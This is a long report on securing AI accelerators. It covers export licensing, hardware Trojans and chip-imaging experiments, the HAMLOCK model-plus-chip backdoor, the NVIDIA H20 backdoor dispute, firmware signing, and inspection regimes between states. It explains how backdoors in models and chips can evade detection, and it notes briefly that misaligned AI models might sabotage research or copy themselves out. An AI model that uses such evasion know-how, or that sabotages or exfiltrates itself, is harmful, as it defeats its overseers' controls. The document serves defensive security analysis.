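The US government can also refuse to let chips leave the country. Under its licence rule of 16 November 2026, BIS can block exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt only if they meet reporting requirements (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, and officials will decide each application individually.

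The rule also covers remote access, which location checks miss. Exporters anywhere need a licence to supply a data centre that will give companies headquartered in China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (BIS's measure of computing power), or about 750 H100s. Data-centre operators and chip exporters must investigate who owns or controls their customers. Singh cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026.

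Restricting sales also burdens honest buyers. The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) warns of higher costs for Thai data centres and an advantage for US cloud companies. A US reseller with a business in Malaysia told Martin that customers who had already passed background checks now faced more compliance requirements. China condemned the rule and hinted at retaliation, according to The Thaiger's *Thailand among five countries facing new US AI chip restrictions*.

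A licence decision also depends on what the applicant says. If Company-1 was Thai, as Tom's Hardware reports, the November rule would have required BIS to approve its purchases, but BIS would have relied on the same allegedly false leases and end-user statements that Super Micro's compliance staff read. The licence would at least have named an approved site. The draft Chip Security Act defines diversion by comparing a chip's location with the one in the licence application, so for the five countries, the November rule creates a record to check a chip's location against.

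## The 2023 chip-imaging experiment: finding changes made in manufacture

Location checks and attestation both rely on a chip's circuits working as the designer intended. A foundry worker who alters those circuits does so before the chip has a key.

The altered chip then receives a genuine device identity key. Its firmware is also genuine, so the chip passes attestation, which doesn't check the circuitry.

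A change to the circuitry can also defeat the checks themselves. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) warn that a processor with altered access controls could let an attacker bypass secure boot and read secret keys. A software update can't remove such a change.

### What a hardware Trojan does

A hardware Trojan usually has a trigger and an effect. The trigger is a rare condition, such as an unusual input or a certain number of months in operation. Until it occurs, the chip behaves normally and passes its tests. The effect might be to shut the chip down, leak data, switch off a protection or make the chip wear out early. A Trojan without a trigger is simpler to build, but its effect is always present and therefore easier to notice.

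According to Dorschel and colleagues, one employee with access to the production files could make the change without the rest of the foundry's cooperation, and so could an outsider who tampers with the files on their way there.

There is little public evidence of real attacks. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) cites documented backdoors in military-grade reprogrammable chips and in secure-boot modules, but acknowledges that incidents in deep-learning accelerators have not been widely observed. Neither *HAMLOCK* nor Dorschel and colleagues' paper identifies a confirmed Trojan in a commercial accelerator. The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that accelerators are free of Trojans, because few people ever take one apart and compare it with its design.

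### Two teams and four chips

*Red Team vs. Blue Team*, which Puschner, Moos and colleagues presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2023, is the best-known public test of such a comparison. Moos had designed several chips for his doctorate and had them manufactured, so the researchers had both the chips and their true layouts. They used four chips from the 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometre process generations, where a smaller number means finer features.

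Nobody can add a Trojan to a finished chip, so the red team altered the layouts instead, as Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* (2023) explains. The comparison works the same way, because the chip and the layout still differ in places the blue team doesn't know.

A chip's layout consists largely of standard cells, small ready-made circuits that each perform one logical operation. Filler cells fill the gaps between them. The red team made ten changes to each layout. In four places, the layout showed filler where the chip had a working cell, as if the foundry had added logic. In the other six, it showed a different working cell from the one on the chip, as if the foundry had replaced one.

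The blue team then looked for the differences:

1. It milled away material from the back of the chip and etched off more silicon with a chemical, choline hydroxide, to expose the layer that contains the cells.
2. It photographed this layer with a scanning electron microscope, taking several thousand overlapping images across the four chips.
3. Software stitched the images together, lined them up with the layout and cut out each cell.
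4. Where the layout showed filler, the software searched for vias, the metal plugs that connect a working cell to the wiring above it. Elsewhere it compared each cell with another of the same type.

In slides about the study, Puschner and colleagues give these results:

| Process | Cells on the chip | Area examined | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Microscope time | Software time |
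|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 2.09 mm² | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours | 2 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 1.85 mm² | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours | 3 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 1.05 mm² | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours | 5 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 0.96 mm² | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours | 4 hours |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes. It also raised 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells, few enough for a person to check by eye. Dust and debris caused 161 of the false alarms, and on the 28 nm chip a single hair can hide a whole row of cells.

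The three changes that went undetected were all replaced cells on the 28 nm chip. The researchers blamed noisy images, and expected a clean room, a microscope built for chips and better software to help. They have published *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2022), a dataset of the images and altered layouts, so that others can try to find the changes.

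The experiment is strong evidence that the method finds small changes in chips of this size and age. But the red team placed its changes at random, and none formed a working Trojan. A real attacker would choose replacements that are hard to see.

### Cells that look alike

Dorschel and colleagues used the published images to test whether better images would have solved the problem at 28 nm. Their software reduces each cell to the positions of its vias, which appear as bright dots, and averages up to 50 examples of a cell type to remove noise. It then scores the similarity of two cell types as the share of dots that line up. If 12 of 16 dots match, the score is 0.75, and identical patterns score 1.

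With this method, Dorschel and colleagues found all 24 replaced cells, including the three the 2023 team had missed. False alarms for replaced cells fell from 343 to 91 on the 28 nm chip. On the 65 nm chip, they rose from 6 to more than 5,000 because the software misidentified bright specks as vias. The researchers therefore recommend using the old and new methods together.

They also compared every pair of cell types that have the same width but different functions. The average similarity score was between 0.35 and 0.37 for the three older processes and 0.5 for the 28 nm process, so the cells at 28 nm look more alike. Five pairs at 28 nm scored 1, as did one pair at 90 nm and one at 40 nm. The closest pair at 65 nm scored 0.97.

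Most of these look-alikes are logical opposites, where one cell outputs a 1 whenever the other outputs a 0. An attacker could replace one with the other without changing the wiring. Dorschel and colleagues showed the consequences by altering the layout of a small open-source processor. Two swaps in the 28 nm version, or three in the 65 nm version, made the processor treat every program as if it had the highest privileges. They tested this in simulation and did not manufacture the chip.

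The 2023 team's hope for better images was therefore only partly justified. Cleaner images would reduce false alarms and reveal more ordinary replacements, but images of this type cannot distinguish two cells whose vias are in the same places.

Chip designers can avoid the problem by not using the look-alike cells. At 28 nm this means excluding nine cell types, which increased the test processor's area by only 0.013% and its power use by only 0.022%. An attacker could still insert one of the excluded cells, but it would no longer look like any cell in the design. The cells have to be excluded before manufacture, so this doesn't help with accelerators already in use.

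### Changes in doping

A chip can contain a Trojan even if every cell has the right shape. Foundries dope silicon, adding small amounts of other elements to control how it conducts. An attacker who changes a transistor's doping can change what it does without changing its outline. Dorschel and colleagues trace this objection to *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans*, a 2013 paper by Becker and colleagues, which described changes that could escape optical inspection and electrical testing.

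Sugawara and colleagues replied in 2014 with *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits*, which showed that an electron microscope can make some doping differences visible. The objection therefore holds for ordinary images but not for every kind. However, Dorschel and colleagues expect it to be difficult and expensive to get doping images of consistent quality across a whole chip, and they left doping changes out of their study.

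More recent work has made some progress. *Full Chip Backside Delayering of 10 nm Node Integrated Circuits* (DiBattista, Chivas and colleagues, 2025) describes removing the layers of a whole chip from the back. The team uses an electron microscope to examine the doping of the wells, the regions in which the transistors sit. They do this before etching away the last of the silicon, because the later etching removes the transistors themselves. A well usually holds many transistors, so seeing the wells is much easier than confirming each transistor's doping.

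### From one square millimetre to a whole accelerator

NVIDIA's H100 has 80 billion transistors on an 814 mm² chip, and a Blackwell GPU has 208 billion on two chips. The largest area imaged in the 2023 experiment was about 2 mm².

At the speed of the 28 nm test, one microscope would need about three and a half years to photograph an H100. The real time would be longer, because the H100's features are much smaller and need sharper images. If the examiner needed one pixel per nanometre and the microscope spent two microseconds on each, a single layer would take more than 50 years. Using many microscopes in parallel could shorten this, but only a state or a very large company would accept the cost.

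False alarms also increase. If an accelerator had one billion cells, which is probably an underestimate, the software would flag about 245,000 of them at the 28 nm rate. Checking each for one minute would take a person more than 4,000 hours. The true rate could be higher, since Dorschel and colleagues predict that cells will look even more alike in newer processes. But they studied only four cell libraries, none of them close to the processes that foundries use for current accelerators.

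Examiners could reduce the work by comparing parts of the chip with each other. A GPU contains more than a hundred copies of the same processor block, so they could investigate any copy that differs from the rest. This would miss a change that the attacker made in every copy. Examiners could also examine only the circuits that store keys and start the firmware, where a small change does the most damage, but they would miss a Trojan elsewhere.

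The stacked memory adds several more chips, made by a different company, to each package. An examiner would have to separate the stack, strip each chip and obtain its layout from that company. The 2023 method has no step for separating a stack, since all four chips examined were single pieces of silicon.

Imaging destroys the chip, so examiners can only test a sample and infer from it whether the other chips were altered. They could miss a change that a foundry insider made to a single batch if their sample came from another batch.

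### Who supplies the layout

The examiner also needs the chip's intended layout, which is among a chip designer's most valuable secrets. NVIDIA could compare its own chips with its layout files, but a customer or a foreign government would have to persuade NVIDIA to share those files or trust NVIDIA to do the comparison.

The method finds only changes made after the layout was final. If an NVIDIA engineer adds a Trojan to the design, the layout contains it, the foundry manufactures it, and every cell on the chip matches the layout. A Trojan in a circuit block from another company would also go undetected. The 2023 study excluded these cases by assuming that every step before manufacture was free of Trojans.

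Catching a designer's change requires checking the scanned layout against the code from which the engineers generated the layout. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists this as an unsolved research problem. Even if the two matched perfectly, someone would still have to read the code and decide whether it does anything malicious.

Designers can try to lay out a chip so that an attacker at the foundry has less room to add a Trojan. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes an exercise in which four teams, totaling 23 chip designers, hardened layouts for a 7 nm process, and three attackers tried to insert Trojans before manufacture. Even the best layouts still had some weaknesses that the attackers could exploit.

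Ordinary controls restrain foundry insiders more easily than microscopes do. Dorschel and colleagues recommend signing the design files, restricting who can open them and logging every change. These controls stop a lone employee or an intruder, but not a foundry whose management is complicit. Dorschel and colleagues concede that no practical defence exists against an attacker with unlimited control of manufacturing.

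### Inspecting a chip without destroying it

Buyers would much prefer a test that leaves the chip working, because they could then test every chip. The available methods differ mainly in how small a change they can detect.

Silicon is transparent to infrared light, so an infrared camera can photograph a bare chip's circuitry through its back. But the light has a wavelength of about a micrometre, so details much smaller than half a micrometre blur. The average cell on the 28 nm chip covered about 0.66 square micrometres, and cells on a current accelerator are far smaller. Infrared imaging could therefore reveal a different chip or a large added block, but not a swapped cell.

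X-rays resolve much finer detail. Fraunhofer IKTS's *Nanoanalytics for Microchips* gives a resolution of 30 to 40 nm for a laboratory X-ray microscope, enough to examine the larger metal wires in a chip. The X-ray examination that Thiergart and colleagues want AI laboratories to do could therefore expose an extra or missing chip inside a package, but it's unlikely to show a change to the cells.

The sharpest X-ray images need a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that fills a building. *Nanolaminography dataset*, from the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland, records a technique that resolves details below 20 nm over large samples. A newer technique reached a resolution of 4 nm on a commercial chip from a 7 nm process. Fattaruso reports in *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* that this is sharp enough to study individual transistors, but that data collection took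 40 hours. In theory, improvements to the X-ray beam could reduce the time to one hour.

The small volume that X-ray methods can image is a bigger obstacle than their speed. Courbon (2019) put that volume at a few dozen cubic micrometres. Newer equipment covers more, but a one-micrometre-thick slice of an H100 contains 814 million cubic micrometres. For the sharpest images, researchers have also cut a small piece out of the chip first, which destroys the chip anyway.

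Testers can also measure a suspect chip's power use and timing, instead of imaging it, and compare the results with those from chips known to be good. Extra circuitry draws a little current and can slow a signal slightly. But two chips of the same model already differ slightly, and this variation hides a small Trojan. If the foundry altered every chip, there may be no good one to compare with. Dorschel and colleagues still recommend these tests as a cheap routine check alongside physical inspection, but warn that they can miss a Trojan with a rare enough trigger.

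### A backdoor split between a model and its chip

All the methods above examine the chip alone. Amgain and colleagues designed HAMLOCK to show that an attacker can divide malicious behaviour between a chip and the AI model that runs on it, so that testing either one alone reveals little.

In the example, the model recognises images, and the trigger is a small red square. The attacker adjusts up to three of the model's neurons, the units that pass numbers through the network, to produce unusually high values when the square is present. The model itself still gives the right answer. A small Trojan in the chip detects the high values, and a second Trojan then changes the model's final scores so that the device gives the wrong answer.

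The model gives correct answers on an ordinary computer, with or without the red square, and testing the chip with a different model is unlikely to produce the values that activate the Trojan. In the experiments, the combined attack worked every time on three standard collections of images, including handwritten digits and traffic signs, and barely affected accuracy on normal images. It also evaded leading methods for finding backdoors in models.

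The evidence is weaker on the hardware side. Amgain and colleagues calculate that the Trojan can add as little as 0.01% to the chip's area and power use, and argue that normal variation between chips would hide it, but they did not test this on hardware. If the attacker worked at the foundry, comparing the chip with the true layout might well reveal the extra circuitry, since the 2023 team found all 16 added cells. The comparison would miss a Trojan that the design house had built into the layout.

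The attack targets specialised chips for small devices. Amgain and colleagues exclude GPUs from its scope, so it is more relevant to a robot with a custom chip than to a data centre that uses H100s.

Testing the finished device is better than testing its parts, because the wrong answers appear only when the altered model runs on the altered chip. The tester still has to find the trigger by chance, and the attacker can make the trigger depend on a sequence of inputs or a delay as well as an image.

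An owner who trains the model in-house isn't necessarily safe either. In one scenario in the paper, the hardware manufacturer receives a clean model and alters it while installing it. Comparing the installed model's hash with the original's would expose the change, but Amgain and colleagues consider it practically impossible to recover the model from a finished device. It would be safer for the owner to load the model, so that the chip supplier never handles it.

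## The Nvidia H20 dispute: firmware signing and trusted insiders

Most of the checks described so far assume that the chip's maker is honest. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), challenged that assumption on 31 July 2025, when it summoned NVIDIA to explain suspected backdoors in the H20. NVIDIA had cut down this GPU to meet US limits on exports to China. A backdoor is a hidden way around a device's security controls, and the CAC worried that someone could use one to track the chips or turn them off from abroad.

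Nobody disputes that NVIDIA made the H20, but proof of origin doesn't help a buyer who suspects NVIDIA. The company controls the firmware and the reference values used to check it, so it could alter the chip and supply evidence that nothing is wrong.

### From the H20 to the H200

The US government restricted H20 sales to China in April 2025, and NVIDIA expected the restrictions to result in charges of up to $5.5 billion. In July, NVIDIA announced that sales would resume, according to TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025). The CAC summoned the company later that month. In its statement, the CAC cited US lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips and claimed that American AI experts had revealed that NVIDIA's location and remote-shutdown technologies were mature.

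The CAC asked NVIDIA for an explanation and supporting documents. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) explains that such a summons is not usually a penalty under Chinese law. NVIDIA replied the same evening that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody a way to access or control them remotely.

China's state-run *People's Daily* demanded "convincing security proofs", according to The Standard's *Chinese state media says Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China*. The Express Tribune's *Nvidia H20 chips ‘unsafe for China’, says Chinese state media* (2025) reported that on 10 August Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, called the H20 unsafe and outdated and reminded buyers that they could turn it down.

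Attention then moved to the H200, a more powerful GPU that President Trump cleared for sale to China in December 2025. In January 2026 the Chinese government reportedly told companies to pause buying it. It then limited purchases to special cases such as university research, according to BGR's *China Is Cracking Down On Nvidia Graphics Cards (For Good Reasons)* (2026). PC Gamer's *China reportedly approves imports of Nvidia's H200 GPU* (2026) reported that the government had relented by March.

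Few H200s have reached China since then. The US Commerce Department has approved the sale to Chinese buyers of about 880,000 chips, including H200s and AMD's comparable MI325X, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026). But The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026) reported that NVIDIA was selling only small numbers of H200s in November 2026 and that the Chinese government was slow to approve purchases.

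Security was probably not China's main reason for holding back the H200. The Decoder's *Despite Trump's approval, China slows Nvidia chip imports to protect domestic industry* reports that officials considered making H200 buyers also purchase a quota of Chinese chips, which would support local chipmakers but do nothing about a backdoor. The H200 and H20 are both Hopper-generation chips, so a regulator convinced that the H20 had a kill switch would have had good reason to keep the H200 out too, unless the government wanted the computing power enough to accept the risk.

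The H200's route to China gives US officials an opportunity to tamper with the chips, which is a separate worry for buyers. The chips are assembled in Taiwan, but the Trump administration requires NVIDIA to send them through the United States so that it can collect a 25% tariff. Snowden's documents revealed that the NSA had tampered with network equipment during shipping. There is no public evidence that anyone has done this to an H200.

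### The evidence each side published

The CAC's statement contains no test results. Yuyuan Tantian's article, which the brokerage Futu carried in English on its news service, gives more technical detail. It describes two ways to build a shutdown mechanism into an H20. In one, the chip's power-management circuit cuts the power or makes the voltage unstable once a condition is met, such as 500 hours of use. In the other, altered start-up firmware checks the chip's location or authorisation before letting it run.

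Both methods are plausible, but the descriptions are not evidence that NVIDIA used either one. The 500-hour example is easy to test, because a chip running continuously would reach the limit in about three weeks. Chinese companies had been running H20s since 2024, so a timer that short would have disabled many of the chips before the article appeared. The chips could still contain a timer set for five years or a shutdown triggered by a rare signal.

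NVIDIA answered in a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which press reports date to 5 August 2025. In it, NVIDIA argues that any built-in backdoor would be a gift to hackers, and compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. The company also cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 NSA encryption chip. The chip gave the US government access to the keys, and researchers soon found serious flaws in it.

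These are good reasons for NVIDIA not to build a backdoor, and the company would lose a great deal if anyone found one. But they don't prove that the H20 has none. The post recommends "independent validation" but doesn't name anyone who has validated the H20 or give any test results.

China could prove that the H20 has a backdoor by showing one chip that shuts down on command, whereas NVIDIA would have to rule out every possible hidden function to prove that it doesn't. China has many H20s, capable laboratories and a strong motive to embarrass NVIDIA, so the lack of a public demonstration is some evidence against a simple backdoor. However, an intelligence service that found one might prefer to keep it secret.

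The CAC's claim about location was better supported. NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence software can estimate which country a GPU is in, although it was optional as of December 2025, according to Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running*.

NVIDIA's blog post distinguished between optional software under the user's control and controls wired into a chip. That distinction became less reassuring in November 2026, when NVIDIA made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some customers. The tool is still visible to the customer and is not a hardware backdoor, but buyers can no longer assume that a feature NVIDIA introduces as optional will stay that way.

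### Signing a firmware update

A maker doesn't need to hide anything in a chip's circuits if it can change the firmware later. Signing is supposed to keep everyone else from doing so. It usually works like this:

1. Engineers write source code, and a build server turns it into a firmware file, *F*.
2. The build server computes the file's hash, *H*(*F*), and sends it to the hardware security module that holds the maker's secret key.
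3. The module uses the secret key to compute a signature, *s*, from the hash.
4. The maker publishes *F* and *s* together, and the customer installs them.
5. The chip computes *H*(*F*) for itself and checks *s* against it with the maker's public key. The factory has fixed this public key, or its hash, in the chip.
6. If the check succeeds, the chip runs the firmware. Many chips also refuse versions older than a minimum recorded in their fuses, so that an attacker can't bring back an old flaw.

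The signature check does not depend on what the firmware does. If an employee adds ten lines of code that stop the GPU on a certain date, and the maker signs the result, the altered file has a correct signature for its new hash. Every customer's GPU therefore accepts it.

Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators in the most sensitive facilities to accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer, even from someone with full control of the host computer. They point out that an attacker who can change the firmware can switch off memory protection, attestation and encryption. The rule protects strongly against outsiders, but it also prevents an owner who distrusts the manufacturer from installing firmware the owner has written or inspected.

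An owner can still refuse an update. A GPU in a data centre normally communicates through its host computer, so keeping the host off the internet also blocks remote commands. Neither measure stops a timer built into the original firmware, and refusing every update leaves known flaws unfixed.

### Stolen keys, careless keys and deliberate acts

Signing has failed several times in recent years. The three failures below all affected computers whose makers relied on the same kind of check, though none involved an AI accelerator.

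In 2023 an extortion group broke into the Taiwanese computer maker MSI and published stolen files. In those files, the security company Binarly found firmware-signing keys for 57 products and keys for 116 products that used Intel Boot Guard, which checks a computer's first firmware before it runs. The factory permanently writes the Boot Guard key's hash into fuses, so MSI could not simply replace the key in computers it had already sold.

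In 2024, Binarly disclosed a flaw known as PKfail. Several hundred computer models, including some from Dell, Lenovo and Super Micro, had shipped with test keys from the firmware supplier American Megatrends, and some of the certificates were labelled "DO NOT TRUST". One of the secret keys had leaked online, and anyone who had it could bypass secure boot on the computers that relied on it.

In 2025 Google researchers showed that they could forge updates to AMD processors' microcode, the low-level instructions that control how a processor works. AMD's signature check computed hashes with an unsuitable function and a key copied from a published example, so the researchers did not need AMD's secret signing key. They demonstrated the flaw with an update that made the processor's random number generator always return 4.

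MSI was the victim of a theft, American Megatrends and its customers were careless, and AMD made a design mistake. A company that wants to avoid these failures can guard its keys, replace test keys before shipping and have specialists review its cryptography. Its customers want to avoid them too, so they can expect the company to cooperate once someone finds a problem.

An attacker can also get malicious code signed without stealing the signing key. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, intruders added malicious code to the company's network-management software on its build system. SolarWinds then signed the software with its own key as usual and distributed it to as many as 18,000 customers.

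Deliberate action by the maker is much harder to deal with, because the people who would normally investigate are the ones responsible. In one well-documented precedent, the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to governments around the world, from 1970 and rigged many of the machines so that the agencies could read the messages. The customers knew who had made their machines, and for decades this gave them false confidence.

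The Crypto AG case shows that a government can use a respected manufacturer against its customers, but it is not evidence that NVIDIA has done the same.

### Remedies for the maker's power

A maker can divide control of its firmware signing key so that, for example, at least three of five people must approve a release. If each person had an independent 1% chance of being corrupt, the chance of at least three being corrupt would be about 1 in 100,000, compared with 1 in 100 for a single signer.

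But the signers aren't independent if they all work for the same company. A chief executive can tell all five to sign, and a government may be able to order the company to comply. The signers may also approve a file without examining it, and five such signatures would not have stopped the SolarWinds attack. Making an outsider one of the required signers would protect much better against the maker. But the outsider could also delay urgent repairs, and NVIDIA would be unlikely to give the Chinese government a veto over its firmware.

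**Public logs.** A transparency log is a public list of releases. The maker can add entries but can't remove any unnoticed. The log combines the hashes of all its entries into a single hash, so changing an old entry changes that hash. A device can check that a release is on the list without downloading all of it. For a log of a million releases, the proof needs only about 20 hashes.

A public firmware log is the most useful remedy against a backdoor aimed at one customer. If a GPU refuses any firmware missing from the log, the maker can't secretly send a special version to a data centre in Beijing, because researchers elsewhere would see the extra entry. However, the maker writes the GPU code that enforces this rule. The log also doesn't expose a malicious release sent to every customer unless someone studies that release.

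With reproducible builds, the maker publishes its source code and exact build tools so that anyone can rebuild the firmware and check that the hash matches the signed release. This would expose code added on the build server, as happened at SolarWinds. It would not expose a backdoor in the source code unless a reader noticed it, and a skilled programmer can make a backdoor look like an honest mistake. Makers also have commercial reasons to keep their source code secret.

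An independent auditor can read the secret source code under a confidentiality agreement. Britain tried this with Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker, at a dedicated centre that opened in 2010. By 2018 the centre's oversight board was warning that it could offer only limited assurance. Huawei's builds were not reproducible, so the examiners couldn't confirm that the code they had read was the code running in British networks. They also found serious security faults, which British officials attributed to poor engineering rather than interference by the Chinese state.

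China's request to NVIDIA resembles Britain's request to Huawei. An audit of the H20's firmware would be far more convincing if the auditors could rebuild the firmware themselves and check that its hash matched the one in the chip. Even then, the audit would cover only the firmware versions they had examined, and not the chip's circuits.

**Revocation.** Some chips have fuses for several public keys, so the maker can permanently disable the key for a stolen signing key and switch to another. MSI's problem shows why chip designers should plan for this before production. Revocation doesn't protect a computer that never receives the update, and it doesn't protect against the maker, who decides which keys to revoke.

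**Open roots of trust.** AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA launched Caliptra, an open-source security block for chips, in 2022. Anyone can read its circuit design and firmware. Caliptra measures the chip's firmware at start-up and signs attestation reports. It can also require the owner's signature on its own firmware as well as the maker's, so the owner can reject a Caliptra update even if the maker has signed it.

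Caliptra makes it harder to hide something in the part of the chip that checks everything else. But it is only a tiny part of an accelerator, whose other circuits and firmware may remain secret. A buyer also has to trust that the finished chip contains the published design, because comparing a chip with its layout is difficult.

### Adoption in accelerators

NVIDIA's existing measures, such as signed firmware and certificate revocation, protect customers well against outsiders but leave NVIDIA in control.

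NVIDIA has done much less to adopt the measures that would limit its own power. In 2022 it began publishing source code for the kernel part of its Linux driver, but the firmware that runs on the GPU remained closed, so outsiders can't rebuild it from source. NVIDIA keeps its reference values on its own server and not in an append-only log. In its public statements on the H20, it doesn't mention an outside signer or an independent audit of the firmware.

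Apple's Private Cloud Compute service shows that a public log is practical for AI servers. The service runs AI models on Apple's own processors, and an iPhone sends data only to servers whose software appears in the log. Apple still designs the phone, the server and the checking software, so the log protects users best against secretly released software that Apple would be embarrassed to publish.

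All four of Caliptra's founders design AI accelerators, which makes wide adoption plausible, but a company's membership in the project doesn't show that a particular accelerator contains the Caliptra block. A buyer would need to check whether the exact model contains it and enforces the owner's signature.

### The SL5 draft's answer

Thiergart and colleagues' draft standard, version 0.1, is written from the position of an AI laboratory that expects a state to attack it. "SL5" stands for Security Level 5, a term from a 2024 RAND report on protecting AI models from theft. The draft assumes an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Thiergart and colleagues want laboratories to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029, so they begin with measures that take years to prepare.

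The draft is a proposal, and the AI companies whose staff contributed to it have not necessarily adopted it. It treats the chipmaker mainly as a partner. Under the draft, laboratories would write security features into their contracts and talk to chipmakers while a chip is still being designed, because the features can't be added afterwards. The draft lists as an open question whether suitable accelerators will be available in time.

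The draft's acceptance tests check whether a sample of accelerators reject unsigned firmware. A chip with a malicious update signed by the chip's manufacturer would pass. Neither these tests nor the draft's physical inspections remove the risk of a backdoor added during manufacture. According to the draft itself, such a backdoor can bypass all the other protections.

Military customers can reduce the manufacturing risk by using factories that the US government has vetted under its Trusted Foundry programme. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that private companies can't use the programme unless they are working for the government.

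The draft calls for several suppliers of critical components where the market allows it. For example, every connection between sites must pass through at least two encryption devices in series, each from a different manufacturer. An attacker who has compromised one manufacturer still faces the other device's encryption.

Buying accelerators from two suppliers protects a laboratory well against shutdown but poorly against theft. If half its accelerators come from NVIDIA and half from AMD, a kill switch in one company's chips would leave the other half running. But if both sets hold copies of the same secret model, a backdoor in either could expose it, so adding a second supplier gives a thief another way in. The suppliers are also not fully independent, because TSMC makes most of the advanced chips for both.

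**Staff vetting.** Staff are vetted at one of five levels, depending on their access to important AI models and the systems that protect them. Everyone completes a background questionnaire modelled on the US government's form for security clearances, and people at the top two levels also go through interviews and reference checks. Staff are rescreened every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Those at the third level must report foreign contacts, and those at the fifth face restrictions after they leave.

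In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting "inherently limited". A company can't search intelligence files, and laws in places such as California and Illinois may restrict how closely it can monitor employees. They suggest that laboratories may need classified contracts, government information or new laws.

The draft extends the levels to outside developers with access to critical hardware. This would be hard to enforce at a company the size of NVIDIA. Although a laboratory can refuse to hire someone, it has little power to decide who signs its supplier's firmware.

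**Two-person rules.** Two authorised people must be present at all times in the areas that hold the protected systems, and visitors need an escort. Sensitive operations on a model or its encryption keys also need two approvals, including one from someone at the highest vetting level. The draft recommends enforcing this cryptographically, for example by giving each person only part of a key. The NIST guidance it builds on suggests rotating the pairs to make collusion harder.

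These rules make it much harder for one technician to attach a listening device to a server or copy a model. They apply to the laboratory's staff, not the chipmaker's. A laboratory that fears a malicious update could ask the chipmaker for similar rules on firmware signing, but unless it could send an observer, it would have to trust the chipmaker's assurance that staff follow them.

**Isolation.** The draft's best protection against a dishonest maker is its network rules, which don't depend on inspecting the chip. The protected network has no outside connection, and hardware limits how fast data can leave the enclosed areas where the most valuable models run. At one megabit per second, copying out a one-terabyte model would take about three months, even if every accelerator ran malicious firmware. The draft doesn't specify the rate, so a laboratory would have to choose one that leaves enough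 capacity for legitimate work.

A Chinese company that distrusts the H20 could isolate its servers in the same way, which would also stop anyone abroad from locating them over the internet. Malicious firmware could still corrupt the GPUs' results.

Thiergart and colleagues also count misaligned AI models as an insider threat, since such models might sabotage research or copy themselves out. They leave specific measures to later versions.

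## Chip registries and sampled inspection between rival states

In the H20 dispute, China could only ask NVIDIA for proof about a chip NVIDIA designed. Two states that signed an agreement on AI would have a harder problem, because each would want proof about chips the other owns, guards and perhaps makes. If the United States and China agreed that nobody would train a very large AI model without safety tests, neither would accept the other's shipping papers, firmware or attestation reports as evidence.

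The main proposals borrow from nuclear arms control. They combine a list of all the relevant chips with random inspections of some of them.

### Shavit's 2023 proposal

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, set out the plan on which the later proposals build. (Chinchilla is a large language model.) The plan has three parts:

1. At random moments, firmware on each chip saves a hash of the piece of the AI model in the chip's memory.
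2. The chip's owner keeps a record of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. The record has to account for each saved hash.
3. An international group of governments keeps a directory of who owns each chip.

An inspector picks a chip from the directory and checks its serial number to see whether the owner still has that chip. The inspector then reads the saved hashes, compares them with the owner's training records and checks the logging for signs of tampering.

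Shavit considers the physical visit necessary because an owner with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its attestation. He argues that most such attacks damage the chip in ways an inspector could see. He also assumes that the state being checked will break the rules only if it expects to go undetected, so a good chance of detection is enough to deter it.

Checking the training records is the least developed part. Existing methods rerun short stretches of training and compare the results, but researchers have produced false records that pass these checks. The records also contain trade secrets, so Shavit proposes examining them on a neutral computer cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection.

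### flexHEG and the six layers

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG) move compliance checks from the accelerator to a separate device. Petrie and Aarne (2025) describe the two components of flexHEG in *Part II* of a three-part report. A guarantee processor monitors the accelerator and signs a statement that the accelerator followed the agreed rules, without revealing the model. A secure enclosure protects the processor and accelerator from tampering. The guarantees are flexible because the parties can update the rules if enough parties approve.

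They prefer to put the guarantee processor on the network card, because data travelling between servers passes through the card. The processor can then check the accelerator's traffic without relying on the accelerator's own reports.

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Any one layer, if complete, could in principle verify an agreement on its own, and several used together would compensate for each other's failures.

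| Layer | Evidence it would give | Who could falsify it |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the accelerator | Signed records of the code and data used | The chip's designer or foundry, or an owner who extracts its key |
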